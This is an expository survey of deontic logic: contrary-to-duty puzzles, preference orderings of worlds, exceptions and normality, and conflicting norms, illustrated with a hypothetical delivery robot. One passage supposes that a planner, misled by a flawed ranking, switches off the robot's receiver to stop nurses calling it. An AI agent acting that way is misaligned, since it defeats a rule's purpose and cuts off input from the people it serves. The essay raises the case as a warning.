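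Adding time to the logic seems to help with the promise. In temporal deontic logics, the ideal worlds at a given moment come only from those that share the actual past. By Saturday, the worlds in which you helped your friend are out of reach, and in the best of the rest you apologise. Prakken and Sergot (1997), in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, at first thought that this settled such cases, but then noticed a gap. Suppose you have to attend a neighbour's birthday party and, later, pay your taxes. You miss the party. None of the futures that were ideal before is still possible, so the logic needs a new set. That set should contain only futures in which you pay your taxes, since missing a party doesn't cancel a tax bill. The new ideal futures must therefore resemble the old ones as far as possible, and branching time alone doesn't guarantee this. Without such a guarantee,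 the logic might not count it as a further failure when a robot that has entered the zone turns back, as in T5.

### The gentle murderer

Appealing to time does not help with a puzzle that Forrester published in 1984. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to kill him gently. Smith kills Jones. With $k$ for killing and $m$ for killing gently, the sentences become $O\neg k$, $k\to Om$ and $k$. The last two give $Om$. Killing gently logically implies killing, so by the consequence principle $Om$ gives $Ok$. Adding the fact that Smith kills Jones to the two norms therefore yields the conclusion that he ought to kill him.

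N2 avoids this problem only because of its wording, since a robot can sound its horn without crossing the zone. If the norm were "cross the zone in a single step", obeying it would imply crossing, and any robot that crossed would have been obliged to cross.

Several replies block the inference from "kill gently" to "kill", but each has a drawback. One writes the second sentence as $O(k\to m)$, but the ban on killing implies both this and $O(k\to\neg m)$, which requires Smith to be brutal if he kills. Another gives up the consequence principle. There are independent reasons to dislike that principle, since it takes us from "you ought to mail this letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it". But Prakken and Sergot point out that someone ordered not to kill must surely be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling, and this inference uses the same principle. They would keep it in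 at least some restricted form.

Another reply treats the condition of an obligation as a state of affairs and its content as an act. This does not fit Forrester's example, where both are acts, or examples where both are states of affairs, such as the presence of a fence and its colour. Prakken and Sergot also keep the ban on conflicting obligations. Dropping it would leave Smith with both a duty to kill and a duty not to.

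One diagnosis is that "if you kill, kill gently" compares non-ideal worlds with one another, ranking gentle killings above brutal ones without making any killing acceptable. Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't express this ranking because it gives all killings the same status.

### Two classes of worlds

Jones and Pörn (1985), in *Ideality, sub-ideality and deontic logic*, had already given non-ideal worlds a role of their own. Governatori, in *Ideality and Subideality from a Computational Point of View*, sets out the system. Every world has at least one ideal version and at least one sub-ideal version, and no world can be both an ideal and a sub-ideal version of the same world. Every world also counts as either an ideal or a sub-ideal version of itself. $O_i\,p$ means that $p$ holds in all the ideal versions, and $O_s\,p$ that it holds in all the sub-ideal ones. Jones and Pörn define two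 further notions from these:

$$\mathrm{Ought}\,p \;=\; O_i\,p\wedge\neg O_s\,p \qquad\qquad N_D\,p \;=\; O_i\,p\wedge O_s\,p$$

So $p$ ought to be the case if it holds in every ideal version and fails in at least one sub-ideal version. If it holds in every ideal and every sub-ideal version, it is "deontically necessary". This distinction fixes a long-standing problem with SDL, in which every logical truth is obligatory, including "the robot is in the zone or it isn't". Here that statement is deontically necessary but not something that ought to be the case, since no agent could fail to bring it about.

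The system also makes Chisholm's sentences consistent. One can write the conditionals as $N_D(g\to\mathrm{Ought}\,t)$ and $N_D(\neg g\to\mathrm{Ought}\,\neg t)$. Neither follows from the other sentences, because each has to hold in both ideal and sub-ideal versions. Every world is a version of itself, so whatever is deontically necessary is true in the actual world. Since Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell his neighbours. In the ideal versions he goes, and so ought to tell them. This second obligation, $O_i\,\mathrm{Ought}\,t$, concerns what would be obligatory if Jones had gone, so it does not contradict $\mathrm{Ought}\,\neg t$.

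The repair still leaves two problems. Jones ought to go and ought not to tell, so in every ideal version of his world he goes unannounced, which is the pragmatic oddity again. And if we formalise the gentle murderer in the same way, the contradiction returns, because $\mathrm{Ought}\,m$ implies $O_i\,m$, which implies $O_i\,k$, while the ban on killing implies $O_i\,\neg k$.

Prakken and Sergot credit Jones and Pörn with seeing that SDL lacks grades of non-ideality. But Jones and Pörn's two classes, ideal and sub-ideal, give only one grade of failure. T2 and T3 are both sub-ideal, and the system does not rank T2 above T3. If we required the horn by making $O_s\,horn$ true, no sub-ideal version could contain a silent robot, so T3 would belong to neither class. A third class would make room for T3, but adding a rule that a robot which forgot its horn must report the lapse would require a fourth.

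### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones took a different route in *Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duties* (2002). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their system, it starts from conditional obligations $O(p\mid q)$, meaning that $p$ is obligatory in any context where $q$ is fixed, provided that $p$ is possible. There are two ways for something to be fixed:

- It is *actually* fixed if it is unalterable given, among other things, what the agents have decided to do.
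- It is *potentially* fixed if it would be unalterable whatever they decided.

What is actually fixed and what is potentially fixed give rise to different kinds of obligation. If $O(p\mid q)$ is true, $q$ is actually fixed, and both $p$ and $\neg p$ are still actually possible, then there is an actual obligation to do $p$. The corresponding rule for what is potentially fixed gives an ideal obligation.

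In the example of the broken promise, you have decided not to help your friend but can still choose whether to apologise. This decision makes the broken promise actually fixed, so you have an actual obligation to apologise. It doesn't change what is potentially fixed, so you also have an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not to apologise. The two obligations use different operators that don't combine, so neither the contradiction nor the pragmatic oddity arises. The two conditional sentences also have the same logical form, as Carmo and Jones wanted.

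The encyclopedia raises two objections to distinguishing two kinds of obligation. First, "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, since keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it look like ordinary obligations in force at different times. Second, it is unclear which kind should guide action. They can't both guide it, because nobody can both apologise and not apologise, and if neither does, the system isn't much use to an agent.

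If actual obligations guide action, as is natural to assume, a ban stops guiding an artificial agent once the agent decides to break it. Suppose the robot's planner commits to a route through the zone while the robot is still at the depot. Staying out is no longer "actually possible", so the robot has an actual obligation to sound its horn but none to stay out, although it could still change its plan. The ideal obligation remains and can be used to record the violation, but by then the robot is in the zone. Prakken and Sergot make the same point about people. Someone who is absolutely determined to put up a fence still has an obligation not to have one.

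### The holiday cottage

The fence comes from the example that Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, used to develop their own account. The regulations for a holiday cottage include two rules:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

They treat the second rule as an obligation relative to a context, meaning whatever an agent takes as settled when deciding what to do. If the agent takes it as settled that there is a fence, the fence ought to be white, but otherwise there ought to be no fence. $O\neg fence$ and $O(white\mid fence)$ can both be true because they are relative to different contexts.

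The context does not work like an ordinary "if". Putting up a fence does not create a plain obligation to have a white fence. If it did, the consequence principle would turn it into an obligation to have a fence, and Forrester's contradiction would return. The obligation leaves its context only when the condition is beyond anyone's power to change:

$$\Box q\wedge O(p\mid q)\;\to\;Op$$

Here $\Box q$ means that $q$ is objectively settled. The passage of time settles things in this sense, though an owner's stubbornness does not. If a rule requires trespassers to report afterwards, a robot that spent step 1 in the zone now has a plain obligation to report, because it can't undo its trespass. N1 still applies to step 2, so the robot also ought to leave.

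Prakken and Sergot use the example of a considerate assassin to test whether an agent that has broken one norm is still bound by the others. The rules forbid killing and forbid offering anyone a cigarette, but they also require a killer to offer the victim a cigarette first. On one reading, the last rule describes the best worlds that contain a killing, and there is no contradiction because those worlds are bad anyway. But they find another reading at least as natural, on which a killer should stay as close to the ideal as the killing allows. The ban on offering cigarettes then still applies to the killer and conflicts with the requirement to offer one. They think that anyone who writes rules for violators has to respect all the norms in force except the one the violation has already broken.

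The robot's order to deliver therefore still applies inside the zone. The 1996 system contained a principle meant to preserve unrelated obligations in this way, but Prakken and Sergot found that it also allowed inferences they did not want. In 1997 they turned instead to orderings of worlds from better to worse, and reported that the existing logics of this type also had to be extended to handle the assassin example.

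### Violations and exceptions

A third rule in the cottage regulations allows a fence if the cottage is by the sea. Suppose two cottages have identical white fences, one on the coast and one inland. The coastal owner has violated nothing, because the ban on fences does not apply there. The inland owner has obeyed the rule about colour but violated the ban, and still has to pay any fine for having a fence.

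Some logicians tried to avoid the contradictions of contrary-to-duty norms by treating both cases alike. They used nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. "Birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, the presence of a fence would cancel "there must be no fence" and leave only "it must be white". This is consistent, but the inland owner no longer owes a fine, because the ban no longer applies.

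Parent, in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), calls this disappearance of an obligation the "drowning effect" and explains why it matters for software that checks compliance. A program can record a violation only if the obligation still holds, so it records nothing once the obligation vanishes. In the robot example, N2 would cancel N1 whenever the robot entered the zone, and T2 would have no recorded violations.

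An exception to a rule is easy to confuse with a rule about what to do after a violation, because the two can look the same on paper. Parent discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty: you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Like the rule about white fences, the asparagus rule is more specific than the general rule and clashes with it. But being served asparagus does not violate the ban on eating with your fingers, whereas having a fence does violate the ban on fences. Checking whether the condition violates the general rule is a reasonable but imperfect test, since "fences under a metre are allowed" is an exception even though its condition includes having a fence. In unclear cases, someone has to ask whoever wrote the rules what they meant.

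Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, nevertheless defend the view that contrary-to-duty norms are a special kind of exception. They agree that a violated norm stays in force. They propose joining the primary norm and its remedy into a single norm with an ordered "or", so that $A\otimes B$ means "do $A$, and if you fail, make up for it with $B$". Someone who does $B$ has complied, though less ideally than someone who does $A$. The cottage rules become $\neg fence\otimes white$. Longer chains add a level of ideality for each further remedy.

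This gives more than two grades and still records the violation. It suits fines and apologies better than it suits the robot, because sounding the horn warns people but doesn't make up for the trespass. Governatori and Rotolo also describe a norm with a sanction as giving its addressee two options, to obey or to accept the sanction. An agent that takes this literally may treat the fine for a fence as the price of having one. On the chain $\neg zone\otimes horn$, the robot complies at the first level in T1, where it never leaves the depot, at the second level in T2, and not at all in T3. Failing to deliver the medicine in T1 doesn't change the robot's level, because delivery is not a remedy for entering the zone and so has no place in the chain.

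## How did deontic logic come to rank worlds from better to worse?

In 1969, six years after Chisholm published his puzzle, the philosopher Bengt Hansson replaced the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with an ordering. In *An Analysis of Some Deontic Logics*, he assumed a relation of betterness between worlds, so that two worlds can both fall short of the ideal and one can still be better than the other. A conditional obligation then depends only on the best worlds that meet its condition:

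$$O(p\mid q)\ \text{is true}\iff p\ \text{holds in all the best } q\text{-worlds}$$

A $q$-world is a world in which $q$ is true. If $q$ is true everywhere, the formula gives the plain obligation $Op$.

The two rules about the holiday cottage fit an ordering with three levels:

| Level | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Best | No fence |
| Middle | A white fence |
| Worst | A fence of another colour |

The best worlds overall have no fence, so $O\neg fence$ is true. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so $O(white\mid fence)$ is also true. The two obligations can't contradict because they concern the best members of different sets. Unlike in standard deontic logic, the ban on fences doesn't imply that a fence ought to be some other colour, and $O(\neg white\mid fence)$ is false.

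The gentle murderer case requires the same three levels, with no killing at the top, gentle killing in the middle and brutal killing at the bottom. Chisholm's sentences require going and telling to be best, and staying at home silently to be better than staying at home after promising to come. They leave open how going unannounced compares with staying at home.

Hansson's rule does not let us infer $O(p\mid q\wedge r)$ from $O(p\mid q)$, a step called strengthening the antecedent. If it always did, the ban on fences would apply even among worlds that all have fences, where nobody could obey it. *On the Two Faces of Deontics* accepts this restriction as what should follow from the idea of "most ideal worlds". Parent is more concerned about it. A child who hears "don't eat with your fingers" should assume that the rule also covers meals nobody mentioned, and an obligation that doesn't carry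 over to new circumstances gives little guidance. An ordering can make N1 true and still contain no obligation to keep out of the zone on a Tuesday, so whoever builds the ordering has to prevent this.

### Ties, gaps and missing best worlds

The cottage worlds can be ranked one by one from best to worst, but many orderings are not so simple. Ties cause no problem, because if white and cream fences were equally good, the owner of a fence ought to have one or the other and could choose either.

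Gaps are more troublesome. Two worlds are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other, and "best" can then mean either "at least as good as every other world" or "such that no other world is better". In the partial ranking of the five traces by which norms the robot breaks, for example, T2 and T4 (crossing with the horn on) tie above T3 (crossing silently), T5 is at the bottom, and T1 (staying at the depot) is better than T5 but incomparable with the rest.

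With the first meaning of "best", there is no best trace, so everything is vacuously true in all the best traces and therefore obligatory. With the second meaning, T1, T2 and T4 are all best. The robot ought to keep out of the zone or deliver, but neither is obligatory on its own. If it enters the zone, the best traces are T2 and T4, so it ought to sound its horn and go on to the clinic. The ordering thus keeps the unrelated command to deliver in force after the trespass, as Prakken and Sergot wanted.

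An ordering can also lack a best world because there is always a better one. If the hospital measures time in the zone continuously, shorter is always better, and there is no shortest possible crossing, then no crossing is best. Hansson's rule again makes everything obligatory for a robot that crosses, including taking an hour over it. One remedy excludes such orderings by assuming *smoothness*, which requires that every $q$-world either is one of the best $q$-worlds or is worse than one of them.

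David Lewis and others used a different remedy, which Lewis discussed in *Semantic Analyses for Dyadic Deontic Logic* (1974). Under it, $O(p\mid q)$ is true if $p$ and $q$ both hold in some world and $p$ holds in every $q$-world at least as good as that one. A robot that crosses then ought to take less than a second, less than half a second, and so on. No crossing satisfies all of these obligations at once, but the absurd obligation to take an hour no longer follows.

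Lewis's version also treats gaps differently. No other trace is at least as good as T1, so the robot ought to keep out. Apart from T2 itself, only T4 is at least as good as T2, so the robot also ought to deliver. It cannot fulfil both obligations, but the conflict does not make everything else obligatory, which Parent considers the main advantage over Hansson's version. For example, the robot has no obligation to trespass silently, since for each silent trace there is a better one that isn't silent.

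### From norms to an ordering

In these examples, we started with an ordering and derived obligations from it. That is a sensible way to study what "ought" means, but engineers usually start with a list of norms, not an ordering. *On the Two Faces of Deontics* points out that betterness often comes from an explicit statement of which properties are better. Its example is St Paul, who thought it good for a man not to touch a woman, but told those who could not contain themselves to marry, because "it is better to marry than to burn".

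A violation ranking has to derive its ordering from the norms, because nobody can rank every possible trace by hand. Ranking every combination of violations is hardly easier, since three norms give eight combinations and twenty give over a million. Claßen and Delgrande raise this objection in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* (2021) against an earlier approach by Meyer, Dignum and Wieringa, which gives each violation its own label and leaves the designer to say which combinations are worse.

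The simplest construction is the one we used for the five traces. Let $V(w)$ be the set of norms violated in world $w$. Then

$$w\ \text{is at least as good as}\ v\iff V(w)\subseteq V(v)$$

A finite list of norms allows only finitely many sets of violations, so the ranking must be smooth. The problem of ever-shorter crossings returns only if the ranking also measures, on a continuous scale, how long each violation lasts.

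Deriving obligations from an ordering is still useful for checking whether the ordering gives back the norms we started with. On the robot's map, both Hansson's version and Lewis's recover N2 (the norm about the horn). Only Lewis's recovers N1 and N3, because they conflict.

### Turning one obligation into a preference

Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan studied how to get from a single obligation to a preference between worlds. If $a$ is obligatory, then $a$ is presumably better than $\neg a$. But worlds differ in many respects at once, so it isn't obvious what this implies about any two worlds.

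Under the naive rule, an obligation to do $a$ puts every $a$-world above every $\neg a$-world. If $a$ and $b$ are independent obligations, a world where only $a$ is true then ranks above a world where only $b$ is true, because of the first obligation, and also below it, because of the second. This is the *strong preference problem*, and it arises even if an agent could easily do both. If the robot had a second corridor and could deliver without trespassing, the naive rule would still rank T1 (no trespass, no delivery) both above and below T2 (trespass and delivery).

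Van der Torre and Tan's solution was *prohairetic* deontic logic, from the Greek for "choice". *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory* gives two conditions for $O(p\mid q)$ to be true:

1. No world with $q$ and $\neg p$ is preferred to a world with $q$ and $p$.
2. The most preferred $q$-worlds are all $p$-worlds.

The first condition is weaker than the naive rule because it excludes preferences in the wrong direction without requiring any in the right direction. With two independent obligations, neither mixed world may be preferred to the other, and leaving them unranked satisfies both obligations. The second condition is needed because an ordering that ranked nothing would satisfy the first condition for both $p$ and $\neg p$, whatever $p$ is. It excludes such contradictory obligations because the most preferred worlds can't be both $p$-worlds and $\neg p$-worlds.

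Ordering worlds by the sets of norms they violate always satisfies the first condition for every norm on the list. A world that violates a norm cannot be at least as good as one that doesn't, because its set of violations contains something the other set lacks. The second condition can fail, as it does on the robot's map for both N1 and N3. T1, T2 and T4 are all best, but for each of these norms, some of them violate it and others don't. *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, in which Gasparini, Norman and colleagues base their ranking on prohairetic deontic logic, therefore requires a set of norms without conflicts.

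The first condition also causes a problem when some norms matter more than others. If keeping out of the zone matters more than delivering, T1 should rank above T2. But then a world without a delivery is preferred to a world with one, so by the definition the robot no longer has an obligation to deliver, even though that norm is still in force and has only been outweighed in this case. A designer who wants priorities can still use the ordering, but should keep a separate list of the norms.

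Gasparini and colleagues convert their ordering into numbered levels, which suits software for checking systems. A world is at level 1 if no world is better than it. Any other world's level is one more than the largest level number among the worlds better than it. For the robot, if no norm is more severe than another, T1, T2 and T4 are at level 1, T3 is at level 2 and T5 is at level 3. The levels add comparisons that the norms don't support. Gasparini and colleagues treat worlds at the same level as equally compliant, so T1 and T2 now tie. T1 also ranks above T3, although the original ordering left both pairs incomparable.

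### Why rare is not bad

Exceptions cause a different problem. Horty's rules are that you ought not to eat with your fingers ($O\neg f$), but if you are served asparagus, you ought to ($O(f\mid a)$). On Hansson's rule, these together imply $O\neg a$, so you ought not to be served asparagus.

Suppose one of the best worlds contained asparagus. By the first rule, nobody in it eats with their fingers. But since it is one of the best worlds overall, it is also one of the best worlds with asparagus, and by the second rule people eat with their fingers in those. This is a contradiction, so no best world contains asparagus.

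Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. Being served asparagus is unusual but not wrong. The same mistake could affect how an agent behaves. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must enter the zone if a nurse calls it from there. Together with the ban on entering the zone, this rule implies that no nurse ought to call. A planner looking for the best available trace would then have a reason to prevent calls by switching off the robot's receiver.

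Parent's remedy is two orderings, one ranking worlds by how ideal they are and one by how normal they are. The two orderings need different ranking methods because exceptions affect them differently.

For ideality, Parent adapts a method by James Delgrande. It compares the sets of violated norms, as before, but a world does not count as violating a norm if a more specific norm overrides it there. Someone who eats asparagus with their fingers has therefore violated nothing. One norm overrides another if three things are true:

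- What the two norms require is incompatible.
- The overriding norm has a strictly more specific condition.
- That condition is compatible with obeying the general norm.

The last requirement keeps "if you kill, kill gently" from overriding the ban on killing, because nobody can kill while obeying the ban.

To rank worlds by normality, Parent uses a lexicographic method by Daniel Lehmann. It sorts statements about what is normal by how specific they are, counts how many a world falsifies at each level, and compares worlds at the most specific level first. For example, the statements might be "normally you don't eat asparagus" and "in a restaurant, you normally do". Eating asparagus in a restaurant falsifies the first statement, and not eating it there falsifies the second. The lexicographic method ranks the world where you don't eat it as less normal because the statement about restaurants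 is more specific, whereas a simple count would rank the two worlds equally.

Under this method, exceptions still make a world less normal, but not less ideal. For example, a penguin that can't fly is normal for a penguin but is still an unusual bird.

Parent then combines the two orderings. $O(p\mid q)$ is true if, among the most normal worlds with $q$ and $p$, there is one such that no most normal world with $q$ and $\neg p$ is at least as good. If the only statement about normality is that you normally aren't served asparagus, there are four kinds of world:

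| Asparagus? | Fingers? | Norm violated | Normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | Yes |
| No | Yes | The general ban | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | None, since the exception overrides the ban | No |
| Yes | No | The asparagus rule | No |

To test the ban on eating with your fingers, we compare the most normal world where you don't (first row) with the most normal world where you do (second row). The first is better, so the ban holds. If we compared all worlds instead, the third row would be as good as the first, and the ban would disappear because of the drowning effect. To test whether you ought to avoid asparagus, we compare the first two rows with the last two. The third row is at least as good as both of the first two, so you have no obligation to avoid it.

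Parent also proves when norms on the list survive:

- An obligation $O(p\mid q)$ carries over to $q\wedge r$ if no norm on the list overrides it and $p$, $q$ and $r$ can all be true together. The ban on fingers therefore extends to asparagus until somebody adds the asparagus rule. A rule about putting your napkin on your lap extends to asparagus either way.
- An obligation that some norm does override still holds in general if the list declares the conditions of all its exceptions abnormal. The obligation must also be possible to fulfil, and it must not be a foregone conclusion that everyone fulfils it in the most normal worlds.

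For the second result, whoever writes the norms has to state that nurses normally don't call, so that the ban on the zone can be kept alongside the rule about nurses. This statement sets a default context and is not an estimate of how often calls occur, so it would be a mistake to generate it automatically from call records.

Parent's system has no priorities among norms, which he leaves for future work. It therefore can't rank T1 against T2.

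### A check from another kind of logic

Some logicians calculate obligations directly from the list of norms, without ordering worlds. In *constrained input/output logic*, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2001, a norm is a pair $(q,p)$, read as "if $q$, then $p$ is obligatory". Given a situation, we find every set of norms whose combined output is consistent with it but would become inconsistent if we added any other norm from the list. Whatever follows from each of these sets is obligatory.

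If the robot is in the zone, N1 is inconsistent with the situation. The largest set of norms consistent with it contains N2 and N3, so the robot ought to sound its horn and deliver. We got the same answer from the best traces that enter the zone.

Parent proves that this agreement is general. The proof requires rewriting each norm so that its condition excludes cases where a more specific norm overrides it. If there are also no statements about normality, Hansson's rule applied to the ordering by violated norms gives exactly the same obligations as constrained input/output logic. For Lewis's version, Parent proves only that every obligation from input/output logic also follows from the ordering. A designer who uses Hansson's version can therefore reason with either the list or the ordering, at least when there are no statements about normality.

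### From worlds to actions

Possible worlds are static, but agents choose actions one after another. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) ranks sequences of actions instead. The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. The paper describes complex actions in Golog, a programming language built on this logic. A rule $\delta\Rightarrow\gamma$, where $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are small programs, means that an agent committed to $\delta$ ought to do $\gamma$.

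They illustrate the method with the gentle murderer, but the robot's rules "keep out of the zone" and "if you enter, sound the horn" have the same structure. The ranking works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all the rules, $R_0$.
2. Find the rules whose conditions the agent cannot carry out while obeying every rule in the set. These form the next set, $R_1$. Here it contains only the rule about the horn, because the robot can't enter the zone while keeping out of it.
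3. Repeat the step with the new set until the sets stop changing. A robot can enter while obeying the rule about the horn, so $R_2$ is empty.
4. Give each action the number of the first set whose rules it obeys completely.

Staying out gets rank 0, entering with the horn on gets rank 1, and entering silently gets rank 2, without the designer having to rank anything by hand.

Claßen and Delgrande also define obligation more strictly than Hansson did. A program is obligatory only if it leads to all of the best reachable situations and to no others. This blocks the inference from an obligation to mail a letter to an obligation to mail or burn it, since burning it would not lead to one of the best situations.

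Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that their method treats what is rare as bad. They give the agent two rules: don't eat with your hands, but do eat pizza with your hands. Eating other food with cutlery gets rank 0 and eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, so an agent that minimises its rank will avoid pizza, although no rule forbids it. The method comes from research on what is normal, where it is appropriate to place exceptions lower. Claßen and Delgrande suggested Delgrande's other method as a possible remedy, and Parent later used that method for ideality.

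Some rules concern the order of actions. Chisholm's second sentence tells Jones to announce his visit before he goes. The 2020 paper handles this only if the visit follows in the next step. In 2021, Claßen and Delgrande added conditions of the form "within $k$ steps, eventually do this". In their ranking of Chisholm's example, telling the neighbours and then helping gets rank 0, not telling them gets rank 1 whether or not Jones helps, and telling them without helping gets rank 2.

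Both papers rank a whole course of action by adding up the ranks over time. Each bad action makes the total worse, and later actions are not meant to cancel it out. The first paper also shows how to include the total in an ordinary description of actions, as a number that starts at 0 and rises with each bad action, so that a standard planner can minimise it.

The rules apply afresh at every step, which suits a ban but not a one-off task. Under "deliver within six steps", a robot that delivered at step 2 would soon collect a penalty at every step for not delivering again. If we leave delivery out, the two rules about the zone give these totals:

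| Trace | Steps in the zone | Total rank |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None | 0 |
| T2 | One, with the horn | 1 |
| T3 | One, silent | 2 |
| T4 | Three, with the horn | 3 |
| T5 | One, silent | 2 |

T3 now ranks above T4, because one silent step adds exactly as much to the sum as two steps with the horn on. The norms don't imply this equivalence. The rank of 2 meant only that silent entry was two levels below staying out, but adding the ranks treats it as an amount. Claßen and Delgrande call the sum a simple model and say that many others are possible.

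### Better, but by how much?

An ordering by violated norms doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another, which matters when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose the robot's horn is faulty. If the robot crosses at once, the result is certain to be T3, a silent crossing followed by a delivery. If it restarts the horn first, there is an even chance of T2, where the horn works, or T5, where the horn fails in the zone and the robot has to turn back.

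The ordering puts T2 above T3 and T3 above T5, but this doesn't determine whether the robot should restart its horn. Suppose the penalties for T2, T3 and T5 are 1, 2 and 10. Restarting then has an expected penalty of 5.5, compared with 2 for crossing at once. If the penalty for T5 is only 2.5, which also fits the ordering, the expected penalty for restarting falls to 1.75 and restarting becomes the better choice.

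We can compare some risky choices without knowing how much better one outcome is than another. If T2 is better than T5, a plan that gives T2 with probability 0.9 and T5 otherwise is better than one that gives T2 with probability 0.8 and T5 otherwise. But in the example of the faulty horn, restarting could be better or worse than crossing at once, depending on how much better some outcomes are than others.

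Gasparini and colleagues prefer levels of severity to amounts. If a robbery typically earns six months in prison and a murder 25 years, one murder would equal 50 robberies, and they think it a fallacy to reason this way about how serious violations are. This is a fair warning against taking the amounts from a table of penalties, but it doesn't settle what the robot with the faulty horn should do. If the robot minimises expected cost, crossing at once is right only if the step from T3 down to T5 is at least as large as the step from T2 down to T3, and someone has to judge whether it is.

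## What happens when norms conflict?

None of the orderings built from the norms themselves could settle whether T1, where the robot stays at the depot, is better than T2, where it crosses the zone with its horn on and delivers. The robot can keep out of the zone (N1) or deliver the medicine (N3), but on this map it can't do both. Conflicts like this seem common, but Goble (2009) points out in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that standard deontic logic (SDL) makes them logically impossible.

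### Contradictory orders and unlucky circumstances

Some norms contradict each other outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example in which you have promised Jones that you would meet him now and promised Smith that you would not meet Jones now.

N1 and N3 conflict only because of the map:

$$O\neg zone\ \wedge\ O\,delivered\ \wedge\ \neg\Diamond(\neg zone\wedge delivered)$$

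Here $\Diamond$ means "it is possible in the circumstances". The encyclopedia calls such conflicts contingent, and criticises most conflict-tolerant logics for dealing only with contradictory pairs. Contingent conflicts are also harder to find in advance. A careful reader can spot a contradictory pair in the rule book, but finding the conflict between N1 and N3 also requires knowing which corridors are open today.

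### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

As we saw with Chisholm's puzzle, deleting the principle that obligations never conflict is not enough to fix SDL. Two other principles cause trouble when $Op$ and $O\neg p$ are both true. One is the consequence principle from earlier, which says that if $p$ logically implies $q$, then $Op$ implies $Oq$. The other is *aggregation*, which takes us from $Op$ and $Oq$ to $O(p\wedge q)$.

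1. By aggregation, $O(p\wedge\neg p)$.
2. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so $p\wedge\neg p$ implies $q$.
3. By the consequence principle, $Oq$.

Since $q$ could be anything, everything is obligatory. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*.

The contingent conflict also leads to a contradiction, though by slightly different steps. Aggregation gives $O(\neg zone\wedge delivered)$, an order to deliver without entering the zone. This order isn't contradictory, so it doesn't cause an explosion by itself. But many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", or $Op\to\Diamond p$, a principle they associate with Kant. It then follows that the robot can deliver without entering the zone, which contradicts the map.

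A good repair should avoid the explosion without disabling norms unrelated to the conflict. To test this, suppose the robot also ought to write a log of its errand, and it ought to be the case that if it writes a log, it signs it. The robot should still have to sign its log, whatever we decide about the zone. The encyclopedia uses a test of the same form, about visiting a friend and handing over a letter.

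### Giving up a rule of inference

Goble's logic P drops aggregation, so we can't combine obligations in it. The robot ought to keep out of the zone and ought to deliver, but it has no obligation to do both. That is a sensible description of its predicament. However, we also can't conclude that the robot ought to sign its log, because that requires combining "write a log" with "if you write a log, sign it", even though the two are perfectly compatible.

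A second family of Goble's logics, called DPM, restricts the consequence principle instead. An obligation passes to its consequences only if what it requires is permitted. Contradictions are never permitted, so the derivation stops before step 3. The obligation to sign the log can't be derived here either, without an added premise that the robot may write and sign a log. Restricting this principle alone also does little to help the robot, because aggregation still produces an obligation to deliver without entering the zone.

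Step 2 is invalid in paraconsistent logics. They allow "impossible worlds" in which $p$ and $\neg p$ are both true, so a contradiction no longer implies everything. But this approach also fails the test. In a world where the robot both writes a log and doesn't, "if it writes a log, it signs it" can be true without a signature, because the "if" part is also false, which is enough to make the conditional true.

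More recent logics give up a rule only where obligations conflict. In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte (2010) start from an extension of the logic P and allow aggregation "as much as possible". If the obligations are consistent, their logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic (SDL). The robot should then have to sign its log but not do the impossible.

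### Keeping as many norms as possible

Bas van Fraassen argued in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973) that a logic of obligation should allow for dilemmas. An obvious way to do this is to aggregate two obligations only if they are compatible, which he called consistent aggregation. He ran into a problem with it, and van der Torre and Tan discuss a variant. Together with the consequence principle, consistent aggregation still leads to an explosion:

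1. $Op$ implies $O(p\vee q)$.
2. $p\vee q$ is compatible with $\neg p$, so $O(p\vee q)$ and $O\neg p$ give $O((p\vee q)\wedge\neg p)$.
3. If $p$ or $q$ is true and $p$ is false, then $q$ is true. So $Oq$.

The only reason for $O(p\vee q)$ was the order to do $p$, but the second step combines $O(p\vee q)$ with the order not to do $p$. The formula doesn't show where it came from. Van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language for talking about the imperatives themselves.

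The solution is to group the norms before drawing any conclusions from them. The groups are the same ones that constrained input/output logic uses, called *maximal consistent sets*, to which we can't add another norm without causing a conflict. For N1 and N3 alone there are two, one containing only N1 and the other only N3. There are then two ways to say what the robot ought to do:

- On the cautious reading, something is obligatory if every maximal consistent set requires it. The robot ought to keep out or deliver, but neither is obligatory by itself.
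- On the bold reading, something is obligatory if at least one of these sets requires it. The robot ought to keep out and it ought to deliver, though it has no obligation to do both.

Hansson's and Lewis's versions of the ordering gave the same two answers. The log passes the test on either reading, because the norms about it belong to every maximal consistent set.

Horty's *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994) connected van Fraassen's approach with default logic, a system for drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. His book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) develops a separate deontic logic for each of the two intuitions about moral conflict. I'm not sure that a designer has to choose between them.

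The cautious reading is the safer basis for an instruction because the robot can always follow it, but the bold reading is a better record of what people ordered.

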